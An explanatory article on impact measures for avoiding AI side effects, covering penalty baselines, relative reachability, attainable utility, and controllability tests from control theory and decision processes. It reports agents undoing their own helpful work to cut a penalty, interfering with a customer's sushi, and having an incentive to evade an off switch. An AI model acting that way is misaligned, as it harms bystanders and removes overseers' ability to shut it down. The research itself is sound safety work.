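# Controllability and Impact Measures: Which Environment Changes an Agent Is Responsible For

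## Side effects, impact penalties and what an agent answers for

An impact measure is a number that represents how much an artificial agent changes its environment. Designers subtract it from the agent's reward to give the agent a reason to choose the less disruptive of two ways to do its job. AI safety researchers study impact measures because a designer can usually write down what a machine should achieve but can hardly list everything it should leave alone. A robot whose task is to carry a box across a room will break a vase in its path unless its reward gives it a reason to avoid the vase. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change to the environment that the task did not require.

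An impact measure needs a rule for which changes to attribute to the agent. A room changes even when the robot does nothing. People eat their lunch, a draught shuts a door, and the evening gets colder. If the measure counts these changes against the robot, the robot has a reason to prevent them. One candidate rule from control theory, the mathematical study of how inputs steer a system, would count only the parts of the environment that the agent's actions can influence.

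### The environment as a decision process

Researchers in this field mostly model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards worth less, and a transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

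Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup from the kitchen. Four state variables describe its world: the robot's position, whether the hallway door is open, whether the vase in the hallway is whole, and the temperature outside. A state is one value for each variable. The robot can move, push the door, or take the no-op, the action that stands for doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the no-op the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The world keeps changing during a no-op. The temperature continues to fall, and a draught may still swing the door.

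### The penalised reward

Most proposals fit a form that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write as follows, here slightly shortened:

R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b)

Here s_t is the state at time t, and R_spec is the reward that the designer specified, for instance a point for delivering the cup. The baseline b is the state that the designer compares with the actual one. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between them as a number, and the weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much that number reduces the agent's reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the side-effects literature as typically choosing a baseline, often one where the agent takes no action, and penalising deviations from it.

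Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette to explain why an agent should be penalized for irreversible acts rather than banned from them. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a ban would forbid the task itself. A penalty lets the agent break the eggs when the reward for the omelette is large, but the few seconds it could save by walking through a vase would not outweigh the penalty.

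An impact penalty prevents no damage if λ is too low and leaves the agent doing nothing if λ is too high. Designers usually start with a high value and lower it until the agent begins to work, but Lindner and colleagues point out that the useful range can be narrow. If it is, lowering λ in fixed steps may take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, b = s_0. It requires no model of the environment, but it penalizes the agent for every change since the start, including changes the agent didn't cause. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the example of a clock, whose moving hands take the state away from the starting state and so raise the penalty.

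Inaction from the start replaces s_0 with the state that the environment would have reached by time t if the agent had taken the no-op at every step. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed an early version in 2017, comparing the actual world with one where nobody had ever switched the agent on. The clock no longer adds to the penalty, because its hands move in both worlds. But this baseline introduces a different problem, known as offsetting. Suppose the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the world where the agent did nothing, so the agent is still penalized for the intact vase after rescuing it. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, and it did so in several of the variants that Krakovna and colleagues tested.

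Turner and colleagues therefore introduced stepwise inaction, where b is the state that would have followed if the agent had taken the no-op at the last step only. The penalty applies to each action once, when the agent takes it, and a rescued vase becomes part of the baseline for later steps. However, stepwise inaction misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time it hits the ground, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing, so the breakage goes unpenalized. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates a run of no-ops from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then compares the two futures.

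*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that the repair is incomplete, using the example of an agent that must leave a house to go shopping. The agent opens the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the rollout, the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so it has no reason to close the door. A baseline of inaction from the start does give it a reason, because in that baseline the door never opened and the vase is intact.

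Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of both papers, changed her mind over this case. She said on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, that she had once thought stepwise inaction was clearly better but now preferred something closer to inaction from the start, using the task reward to discourage the bad kind of offsetting. Lindner and colleagues find that unsatisfactory because many tasks have no distinct final state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid shutdown. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

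Both inaction baselines also rely on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, the no-op leads to a crash, so spilling coffee over the seats counts as a negligible deviation from the baseline.

### Two deviation measures

An obvious way to measure deviation is by how hard it is to return to the baseline state. The reachability of state y from state x, written Reach(x; y), is 1 if the agent is already at y, 0 if it can never get there, and otherwise decreases as the best route gets longer. For a current state s_t and baseline state b, the measure 1 − Reach(s_t; b), called unreachability, hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so it penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

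Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in its place, is the average loss in the reachability of all states, compared with the baseline:

d_RR(s_t; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max( Reach(b; s) − Reach(s_t; s), 0 )

The paper's appendix gives the example of a room with two vases. The room has four possible states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. A state counts as either reachable or not, regardless of how many steps it takes to reach. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all four states. Once it has broken the first, it can reach only two, the present state and the one with both broken. It has lost two of the four states, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking both vases leaves only one reachable state, so the penalty is 3/4.

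Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions R_1, …, R_N, which need not resemble the task. Q_i(s, a) stands for the most discounted reward that the agent could collect under R_i if it took action a in state s and acted perfectly for that goal afterwards. The penalty on an action is the total change it makes to these values, compared with the no-op:

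Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op) |

Turner and colleagues then divide by the sum of the Q_i(s, no-op), so the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter. In their gridworlds, where an agent moves around a small grid of squares, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary reward functions were enough. The division also makes λ easier to interpret. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the episode and any chance of earning auxiliary reward.

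The AUP formula uses stepwise inaction as its baseline. Krakovna and colleagues rewrote it as a difference between the values of two states, so it can be paired with any baseline, and observed that relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP with one auxiliary reward function per state. However, relative reachability counts only losses of ability, whereas AUP also counts gains. Turner and colleagues chose to count gains with shutdown in mind. An agent that evades its off switch can do more than one that has been switched off, so a measure that counts only losses would not penalize the evasion. Krakovna and colleagues note that counting gains can also deter the agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

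Neither formula has a term for who caused a change, so a penalty of this form can take that into account only through b.

### The sushi on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld sushi restaurant to show what happens when b is wrong in this respect. A dish travels along a conveyor belt, moving one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, a task unrelated to the food. It can avoid the dish or step into the dish's square and push it off the belt, and both routes take the same number of steps.

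Under the starting-state baseline, the comparison state contains an uneaten dish. Once the customer eats the dish, no state containing it can be reached, and the agent is penalized as if it had destroyed the dish itself. Pushing the dish off the belt keeps those states reachable and takes no extra time, so the agent does this and the customer doesn't get to eat. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Under inaction from the start, the customer eats the dish in the baseline too, so its absence adds nothing to the penalty. The same is true under stepwise inaction, because the belt carries the dish onward whether or not the agent acts.

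The experiment confirmed this. The team trained a simple learning agent with each combination of baseline and deviation measure, over 10,000 episodes and 20 random seeds. They scored the agent on a scale where 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means interference.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Takes the sushi (0) | Leaves it (near 1) | Leaves it (near 1) |
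| Attainable utility | Takes the sushi (0) | Leaves it (near 1) | Leaves it (near 1) |
| Unreachability | Leaves it, as with no penalty | Leaves it (near 1) | Leaves it (near 1) |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. It had no preference between the routes and mostly happened to take the harmless one. A safety penalty with the wrong baseline therefore made the behaviour worse than no penalty. Poor tuning does not explain the failure, since the team tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best performer for each combination.

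The odd result in the bottom row does not count in the measure's favour. The agent can never restore the starting arrangement because the belt has moved on, so unreachability from the starting state is at its maximum whatever the agent does and has no effect on its choices. Krakovna told AXRP that she regards this as an artefact of the gridworld.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in a different set-up, in which a pallet slides towards a person and the agent can block it. Of the seven agents they compared, only the AUP agent with a starting-state baseline did so. These experiments used tiny worlds, and Krakovna's team gave its agents a perfect model of what each no-op would lead to. The results show where the incentive comes from, but not how an agent would behave if it had to estimate its baseline.

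Krakovna and colleagues (2020) turn the example into a definition. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when the task reward is removed and only the side-effects term remains, some policy scores higher than the default course of action, such as doing nothing. They prove that their own method, a close relative of relative reachability with inaction from the start, creates no such incentive in deterministic environments. Defining interference is harder when outcomes are random. If a person comes in and eats the sushi one time in ten, the agent should let them eat it on that occasion and still not ruin the dish on the other nine. Krakovna said on the podcast that she had no satisfactory way to define this.

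### Scope and attribution

The agent in the restaurant mishandled a real change that somebody else made and that it could have prevented. This case raises two separate questions. The first is scope, meaning which state variables the measure should count. The second is attribution, meaning how much of the change in a counted variable is due to the agent's actions and how much to other causes.

The household robot shows why they need separate answers. It can't affect the temperature outside, so leaving that variable out of the measure ensures that the robot is never penalized for it, even with the crudest baseline. The robot can push the hallway door, so the door belongs in the measure, but on a given afternoon the draught may have opened it. Likewise, the agent can move the sushi dish, so a measure restricted to things within the agent's influence would still count it, and with a starting-state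 baseline the agent would still take it.

Existing measures mostly handle attribution through the baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues explicitly say is meant to filter out outcomes the agent did not cause. The measures leave scope to whoever wrote the state description. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so it depends on every distinction the description draws. In their review *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel explain why this matters outside a gridworld. Every action rearranges a vast number of atoms, so somebody has to choose which features count. Restricting the list to large objects does not help much. They repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that works out that its actions will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years, displacing so much mass that the death of all humans looks trivial by comparison.

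The proposed remedies draw on human preferences. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined a list of billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Krakovna, on the podcast, wanted the coarsest description that still separates the outcomes people care about distinguishing, and she doubted that a measure free of human values could be useful. If she is right, the designer must learn a good deal about what people value before the measure works, although impact measures were hoped to reduce the need for such knowledge.

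Control theory looks attractive here. A state variable is influenceable if some choice of the agent's actions can alter its future distribution, and exogenous otherwise. Whether a variable is influenceable depends only on the transition function p(s′ | s, a), so a designer with a good model of the environment could work it out without asking anyone what they value. The definition also doesn't single out one action as "doing nothing", so it avoids the problem with the car on the winding road.

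It would also remove a source of noise. A simulated baseline for a windy day will not have the same wind as the real day, so a measure that compares the two states variable by variable penalizes the robot for the difference. Lindner and colleagues raise a similar worry about chaotic environments. They suggest comparing the probabilities of states under the agent's actions with those under the baseline's, averaged over disturbances that the agent did not cause. Those probabilities are the same for the outside temperature whatever the robot does.

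Control theorists call a variable "controllable" only if the agent can steer it from any value to any other, which is a stronger condition than being able to influence it. The robot can break the vase but cannot mend it, so it can influence the vase's state without controlling it in this sense. A measure that counted only controllable variables would therefore leave out the vase.

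## Controllability in linear control theory

Linear systems are the simplest place to work out what an agent's actions can influence, because a short calculation settles the matter. The state of a linear system is a list of n numbers, x_t, and the next state follows from the current one by

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t

The vector u_t holds the inputs, which are the agent's actions written as numbers. The matrix A describes how the state evolves without any input, and B describes how the inputs affect the state. An input of zero corresponds to the no-op.

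Take a robot, a cart and the weather. The state is x = (p, c, w), where p is the robot's position, c is the cart's position and w is the strength of the wind. Write p′ for the next value of p, and likewise for the others:

p′ = p + u

c′ = 0.5p + c + 0.2w

w′ = 0.9w

The input u moves the robot. The robot's position p affects the cart's speed, adding half a unit per step at p = 1. The wind, which weakens by a tenth at each step whatever the robot does, also pushes the cart. In matrix form, A has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 1, 0.2) and (0, 0, 0.9), and B is the column (1, 0, 0).

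### The rank test

Start the system at zero. After one step the state is Bu_0, after two steps it is ABu_0 + Bu_1, and after n steps it is

x_n = A^{n−1}B u_0 + … + AB u_{n−2} + B u_{n−1}

The inputs can therefore produce exactly those states that are sums of multiples of the columns of the controllability matrix,

[B, AB, A²B, …, A^{n−1}B]

These states make up the reachable subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart through zero. Allowing more than n steps adds no states to it. As Sontag (1998) explains in *Mathematical Control Theory*, each further step either raises the dimension of the reachable set or leaves the set unchanged, and once a step leaves it unchanged, so do all later steps. The dimension can rise at most n times because the whole space has n dimensions.

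A system is controllable if inputs can steer it from any state to any other. This is possible exactly when the controllability matrix has rank n, meaning n independent columns, a condition known as Kalman's rank test. Kalman stated the test for continuous-time systems in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963), and Sontag proves that the same condition works for discrete-time systems.

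For the robot, the three columns are (1, 0, 0), (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The third is twice the second minus the first, so the rank is 2 and the system is not controllable. A unit of input moves only the robot at first. One step later it has moved the cart by 0.5, and two steps later by 1, so the input reaches the cart only through the robot. The last entry is zero in every column, so no input affects the weather after any delay, and the reachable subspace is the plane w = 0.

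If the system starts from a nonzero state, the effect of the inputs adds to what would have happened without them. With w = 1 at the start and no input, the wind carries the cart 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.542 units in three steps. Any inputs during those steps shift the cart's final position relative to that point.

A similar test works for one variable at a time. *Output Controllability of a Linear Dynamical System with Sparse Controls* (2020) gives the general condition for a matrix C that selects the quantities of interest: inputs can steer those quantities to any values if and only if C times the controllability matrix has full row rank. This product is the row (0, 0.5, 1) for the cart, which has full row rank, and (0, 0, 0) for the weather, which does not.

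A single row has full rank if any entry is nonzero. In a linear system with no limit on the inputs, an agent that can influence a variable at all can therefore steer it to any value, and can also undo any change it has made. Influence and control are thus equivalent for individual variables, unlike for a vase, which an agent may be able to break but not mend.

Some authors instead define controllability as the ability to bring every state to zero, which Sontag calls null-controllability. This is the wrong definition for deciding what an agent can influence, because a system that drops to zero after one step regardless of the input satisfies it.

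### The part that inputs cannot move

The gap does reappear for groups of variables. Chen's lecture slides, *Controllable and Observable Subspaces*, give the example of a mass attached to two springs. The state consists of the mass's velocity and the force in each spring, and the input is a push on the mass. A push changes both spring forces, so each one passes the single-variable test. But the springs always stretch together, so if their stiffnesses are k_1 and k_2, the combination F_2 − (k_2/k_1)F_1 never changes, and the controllability matrix has rank 2 rather than 3. In Kalman's electrical example, one voltage source drives both the magnetic flux in an inductor and the charge on a capacitor. When the two components match, the difference between flux and charge decays on its own, and the voltage cannot affect it. A designer who checked the variables one by one would conclude that the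 agent can influence each of them, and would miss the combination that it cannot influence.

To find such combinations, one rewrites the state in new coordinates. Let r be the rank of the controllability matrix. Chen takes r independent columns of that matrix, adds any n − r vectors that complete a basis, and expresses the state in this basis. The equations then fall into two blocks:

z_1′ = A_1 z_1 + A_12 z_2 + B_1 u

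z_2′ = A_2 z_2

The second equation contains no input term because every column of B lies in the reachable subspace, and no z_1 term because A maps that subspace into itself. Kalman based his definition on this form, calling a system completely controllable if no choice of coordinates splits off a group of variables that neither the inputs nor the remaining variables affect. He divided each block again by observability, which concerns what can be inferred about the state from the outputs. The robot system is already in block form, with p and c in the first block and w in the second.

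Which features the inputs can affect does not depend on the choice of coordinates. A linear feature is a weighted sum of the state variables, ρx, such as c − p or 3w. The inputs cannot affect it exactly when ρ times every column of the controllability matrix is zero. In the robot system, only multiples of w meet this condition. A change of coordinates changes the weights, but the robot can still affect the cart and not the wind.

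"The controllable part" of the state is less definite, because the vectors that complete the basis are a free choice. Replace the cart's position by c̃ = c + 2w. Its next value is

c̃′ = 0.5p + c + 0.2w + 2 × 0.9w = 0.5p + c̃

The variables p, c̃ and w give an equally valid block form, in which the wind does not appear in the equation for the controllable block. If the robot stays at p = 0 on a windy day, c drifts but c̃ stays constant, so a penalty on changes in the controllable block would count the wind's effect if the description uses c but not if it uses c̃. Kalman's paper gives a similar example. He put a four-variable system into standard form in two ways, and the second removed two of the links from an uncontrollable variable to other variables. His theorem guarantees only that each part has the same number of variables in every such decomposition. A designer who prefers c to c̃ does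 so because people care where the cart is, but the matrices A and B contain no information about what people care about.

The agent may still need to observe variables it cannot control. Efroni, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Partially Controllable Linear Systems*, give the example of a wind farm. Turbines have a negligible effect on the weather, but a controller that points them into the wind has to react to it. They divide the uncontrollable variables into relevant ones, which affect the controllable variables, and irrelevant ones, such as readings from sensors that a mountain cuts off from the turbines. For a controller that minimises the sum of the squares of all state variables and inputs over time, they prove that the best policy does not depend on how the irrelevant variables evolve. The best policy also stays the same if the designer removes any of the uncontrollable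 variables from the sum, relevant or not, because no policy can change the amount they add to it.

### Input energy

The rank test gives a yes or a no and treats a light push and an enormous one alike. Control theorists measure effort with the controllability Gramian. Over a horizon of T steps it is

W_T = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + … + (A^{T−1}B)(A^{T−1}B)ᵀ

where ᵀ turns a column into a row. The energy of a sequence of inputs is the sum of their squares. If W_T is invertible, the least energy that takes the system from zero to a target state z in T steps is

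E = zᵀ W_T⁻¹ z

Sontag proves the continuous-time version and a formula for the unique input sequence that achieves the minimum. If some direction is unreachable, W_T has no inverse and the calculation must be restricted to the reachable subspace.

Suppose the robot must move the cart by 1 in three steps and return to 0. Without the weather, W_3 has the rows (3, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.25), and its inverse has the rows (5/6, −1) and (−1, 2). For the target z = (0, 1), the minimum energy is 2, reached by the inputs (1, 0, −1). The first input moves the robot to 1. The cart then rolls half a unit during the second step and another half during the third, while the last input returns the robot to 0.

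More time makes the same job much cheaper:

| Steps allowed | Cheapest inputs | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1, 0, −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.4 | 0.4 |

An exercise in Sontag's book shows the same pattern in continuous time. An input drives one variable, which sets the speed of a second, and the energy needed in the worst direction grows as the inverse cube of the time available. The energy also depends on the target. If the robot may end up anywhere, moving the cart by 1 in three steps takes an energy of only 0.8.

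Unlike rank, energy depends on units. Moving the cart one centimetre takes a ten-thousandth of the energy needed to move it one metre, so comparing the energies of two different variables requires deciding what counts as a comparable change in each.

### When the model comes from data

A designer usually has to estimate A and B from measurements, and small errors can change the result of the rank test. Sontag proves that almost all pairs of matrices are controllable, and that any uncontrollable pair has controllable pairs arbitrarily close to it. He warns that an estimated system will therefore nearly always look controllable, even if the true system is not.

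Suppose noise in the data produces the estimate w′ = 0.9w + 0.001p for the wind. The columns become (1, 0, 0), (1, 0.5, 0.001) and (1, 1.0002, 0.0019), which are independent, so the rank is 3. A rule that counted everything within the agent's influence would now make the robot responsible for the wind. The error can be detected from the energy required. Changing the wind by 1 in three steps would take about 217,000, compared with 0.8 for the cart.

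Sontag describes a more direct check, which computes the smallest change to A and B that would make the system uncontrollable. In this example that change is at most 0.001, since deleting the spurious entry is enough. Efroni and colleagues correct for spurious entries within their learning method, by setting every estimated entry smaller than the likely error to zero and shrinking the others by that same amount. This correction relies on the recorded variables already separating the blocks, as p, c and w do. It also erases any real effect smaller than the likely error.

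### Using only the pattern of connections

Ching-Tai Lin introduced structural controllability in 1974. It depends only on which entries of A and B are zero. A pattern of zero and nonzero entries is structurally controllable if at least one choice of values for the nonzero entries makes the system controllable, in which case almost every choice does.

An engineer can check this on a diagram with an arrow for each nonzero entry. Each variable must have a chain of arrows leading to it from an input. In the robot system, arrows run from the input to the robot, from the robot to the cart, and from the weather to the cart. The only arrow into the weather comes from the weather itself, so no choice of values for the nonzero entries would let the robot affect it.

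Such chains are necessary but not always enough. In Chen's example, arrows lead from the push to both springs, but each spring's only incoming arrow comes from the velocity of the mass. Because this one variable drives both springs, they cannot be steered independently, whatever their stiffnesses. Kalman's network, by contrast, has a structurally controllable pattern, and control fails only when the component values match exactly. To exclude such coincidences, engineers use strong structural controllability, which requires the system to be controllable for every choice of values that fits the pattern. *A Unifying Framework for Strong Structural Controllability* (Jia, van Waarde and colleagues, 2019) extends this to patterns in which some entries are zero, some are nonzero and some could be either. Without the weather, the robot and the cart pass this stricter test, because they remain controllable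 whatever the other entries are, as long as the input moves the robot and the robot moves the cart.

The pattern is useful to a designer because it requires knowing only what acts on what, not how strongly. But it can't show that an effect is negligible. A robot's motor warms the air slightly, and an arrow for that effect would count as much as the arrow from the robot to the cart.

### Outside linear systems

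All these tests assume that the effects of separate inputs add up, which is not true in most environments. Engineers often approximate a nonlinear system near an equilibrium with a linear one, using the derivatives of its dynamics with respect to state and input as A and B. If the controllability matrix of the approximation has full rank, inputs can steer the real system between states close to the equilibrium. Sontag notes that this approach helps answer questions about local controllability, but that the general problem is far harder.

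A low rank proves even less, because a system can fail the rank test and still be controllable. The linear approximation of a car near a standstill rules out sideways motion, since the pedals and steering wheel don't produce any directly, yet drivers get into parking spaces by combining forward and backward turns. Similarly, if the robot can move the cart only by touching it, small movements from across the room have no effect on the cart. The rank test there classifies the cart as uncontrollable, even though the robot could drive over and push it.

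Checking n steps is also no longer enough. One of Sontag's exercises has two state variables, and each step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and by the input. From the state (1, 0), the states reachable in exactly T steps lie on the line x_2 = T x_1, so each additional step adds a new line, no matter how large T is.

The vase in the hallway does not have even a local approximation, because it is either whole or broken and there is no small change from which to calculate a rate.

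## Which variables an agent can influence in a decision process

In a Markov decision process, a designer can find out whether an agent influences a vase by comparing the transition probabilities under different actions, without using rates of change.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out such a comparison for a different purpose. They wanted to speed up reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In their main example, a controller adjusts the settings of a mobile phone network and loses reward for every customer with a slow connection. Demand rises and falls with the news and traffic accidents, so the controller needs many trials to tell whether a new setting helped.

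They divide the state into two parts, s = (e, x), and call x exogenous if the transition function factors as

p(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = p(x′ | x) · p(e′ | e, x, a)

for every state and action. The factor p(x′ | x) contains neither the action a nor the other part of the state, e. The agent therefore cannot change x directly, and it cannot change x by changing e first. The factor p(e′ | e, x, a) may contain everything, so exogenous variables can still affect e. In the phone network, atmospheric conditions affect the signal, but nothing the controller does affects the atmosphere.

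Papers in this field call e endogenous. The equation can still hold when a designer leaves some exogenous variables in e, so e can match the set of variables the agent can influence only when x is as large as possible.

### What other versions of the split assume

Trimponias and Dietterich (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards*, made two changes. They let e′ depend on x′ as well as x, so that a gust of wind can slam a door within a single step. They also gave a causal definition. A set of variables X is exogenous over a horizon of H steps if, for every time t before H and every action a,

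P(X_{t+1}, …, X_H | X_t, do(A_t = a)) = P(X_{t+1}, …, X_H | X_t)

The expression do(A_t = a) means that someone sets the action to a, rather than observing which action the agent picked. If a robot shuts the windows whenever the barometer falls, an observer can use the shut windows to predict rain, but making the robot shut them on a dry day will not cause rain.

Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, 2026) use the 2018 equation and also assume that the agent already knows p(e′ | e, x, a). In one of their tests, a taxi knows how its own moves work but has to learn how often traffic blocks three points on its map. It can learn this without experimenting, because the traffic follows the same pattern whatever the taxi does. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, 2023) make a similar assumption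 for tasks such as assigning virtual machines to servers in a data centre, where the exogenous part is the stream of customers' requests.

A stricter version comes from Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, a separate paper from the one about wind farms. Their equation is

p(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = p(x′ | x) · p(e′ | e, a)

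The exogenous variables x do not appear in the second factor, so they cannot affect e. If the reward also depends only on e and the action, an agent can ignore x, as a person walking along a forest trail can ignore the birds overhead.

| Version | Can x affect e? | Can x affect the reward? | What the agent knows in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietterich and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Nothing about the dynamics |
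| Trimponias and Dietterich | Yes, even within a step | Yes | Nothing about the dynamics |
| Efroni and colleagues | No | No | An upper limit on the number of variables in e |
| Sinclair and colleagues | Yes | Yes | How e responds, and the reward function |
| Maran and colleagues | Yes | Yes | How e responds |

A designer cannot use the conditions that Efroni and colleagues impose to set the scope of an impact measure. If the wind moves the door, their equation puts both in e, although no action affects the wind. If a heating robot earns more reward on warm days, the outside temperature must also be in e. An impact measure that covered everything in e would therefore count changes in the weather. A designer also cannot infer that a variable is exogenous because the reward does not depend on it. The reward for fetching a cup does not depend on the vase, and impact measures are needed because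 rewards omit such variables.

Filtering out exogenous variables can also make an agent worse at its own task. Sinclair and colleagues object that the resulting policies ignore demand and so allocate resources badly.

Dietterich and colleagues assume that the reward is a sum, R_exo(x) + R_end(e, x, a), but this is not part of their definition of exogenous. Under this assumption, the designer can drop R_exo without changing which policy is best, as with the uncontrollable variables in a linear system. If the reward does not split in this way, the designer cannot use this simplification, but x is still exogenous.

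### Following arrows from the action

A designer who knows which variables affect which others can use a diagram to find the variables an agent can influence. For example, a robot beside a hallway door can push the door open, hold it shut or do nothing (the no-op). The weather affects the wind, and the wind can also blow the door open. Wind coming through the open door can knock over a vase that the robot never touches.

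The diagram has one arrow for each direct effect on a variable's next value:

action → door, wind → door, door → vase, wind → vase, weather → wind

Each variable also has an arrow to itself, because its next value depends on its present one. The procedure is then:

1. Mark every variable that has an arrow from the action.
2. Mark every variable that has an arrow from a marked variable, and repeat until a round adds nothing.
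3. Call the unmarked variables exogenous.

Step 1 marks the door. The next round marks the vase, and the round after that adds nothing, so the wind and the weather are exogenous. Arrows run from the wind to both marked variables, but not back. In the notation of the factored equation, e = (door, vase) and x = (wind, weather).

A designer who stopped after step 1 would miss the vase. Suppose it is windy, the door is closed and the vase is whole. The wind has a 0.8 chance of persisting to the next step. If the robot takes the no-op, the wind has a 0.1 chance of blowing the door open, and in each step with wind and an open door, the vase has a 0.5 chance of falling and breaking.

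| Robot's first action | Chance the vase is broken after one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Push the door open | 0 | 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| No-op | 0 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 |
| Hold the door shut | 0 | 0 |

After one step, the three actions give the same result for the vase. This holds from any starting state, because the vase's next value depends on where the door is now, not on where the robot is moving it. The results differ only after two steps, so a one-step test would miss the robot's influence on the vase. The factored equation also covers a single step, but it avoids this mistake because it rules out any effect on x′ from e as well as from a. The vase therefore cannot belong to x while the door belongs to e.

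Trimponias and Dietterich prove that a variable is exogenous in their causal sense exactly when no chain of arrows leads from any action to any later value of that variable. The weather and the action are connected in the diagram because arrows from both point to the door. But two causes of the same event are statistically independent until the event is observed, so pushing the door does not change the odds of a storm.

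In the other direction, the theorem shows only that if a chain exists, the action matters for at least some choice of probabilities, but perhaps not for the actual ones. Suppose the robot can only nudge the door between closed and ajar, while a person sometimes opens it fully, whether or not the robot has nudged it. Only a fully open door lets in enough wind to topple the vase. Arrows still run from the action to the door and from the door to the vase, but nothing the robot does changes the probability that the vase falls. Recording "ajar" and "fully open" as separate variables would remove the false link.

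The procedure can therefore mark too many variables, but it never misses one that the agent can influence as long as the diagram includes every real effect. For an impact measure, marking too many variables is safer than missing some. As with structural controllability, an arrow does not show how strong an effect is.

The unmarked variables together form the largest exogenous set. Trimponias and Dietterich show that this set is unique, because if each of two sets is unaffected by anything outside it, so is their union. Smaller sets are less reliable. Choosing the weather alone satisfies the factored equation but leaves the wind in e, where an impact measure would count it. Choosing the wind alone does not satisfy the equation, because the wind's next value depends on the weather, which would then be part of e.

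### Why two-way control is the wrong criterion

In a decision process, a variable is controllable in the strict sense if, for any two of its values, some policy takes it from one to the other. Influence and control are the same for single variables in a linear system, so the rank test covers both, but they differ in the hallway.

| Variable | Can the robot influence it? | Can the robot move it between any two values? |
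|---|---|---|
| Door | Yes | Yes |
| Vase | Yes | No |
| Wind | No | No |
| Weather | No | No |

A measure limited to controllable variables would omit the vase because the robot can't restore it. The same applies to letters the robot might burn and files it might delete without a backup, so the measure would count only damage that the robot can undo. Relative reachability, by contrast, penalises an agent for making states impossible to reach.

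Under this criterion, designers could also reduce what a machine is responsible for by making it worse at repairs. A robot with glue and enough skill to mend the vase would be responsible for it, but the same robot without the glue would not.

Chance creates a further problem. Pushing the door open raises the probability of a broken vase to 0.4, but the robot cannot guarantee the breakage because it cannot make the wind blow. If control means bringing about a chosen value with certainty, the robot does not control even the change from whole to broken. If control only requires bringing about the value with some probability, the robot does control that change, but it still cannot change the vase from broken to whole.

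The principle that people are responsible only for what is under their control does not support the stricter test, because control in the everyday sense requires having had an alternative, not the power to reverse the result. The robot had an alternative when it could have held the door shut. Similarly, a person who drops a borrowed vase is still to blame even if nobody can mend it.

The literature's terms make it easy to confuse influence with two-way control. Maran and colleagues call e the "controllable" part of the state, but they mean only that actions affect it. One of their examples is a reservoir whose operator can release water but cannot add any. In a drought, the operator can lower the water level but cannot raise it, so the level fails the test for two-way control even though the operator can influence it.

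### Current state, time horizon and action set

Whether an agent can influence a variable depends on the state the agent starts in, how far ahead the designer looks, and which actions the agent can take.

Once the vase is broken, every action leaves it broken, so the robot can no longer influence it. Other variables can be influenced only later. For example, a robot outside a locked room can't affect anything inside until it finds the key. Efroni and colleagues point out that an action may have a large effect on a variable only in one particular state, and that the agent may need to plan to reach that state. An agent that tries each action only in its present state, or in states it reaches by chance, can therefore miss variables it could influence.

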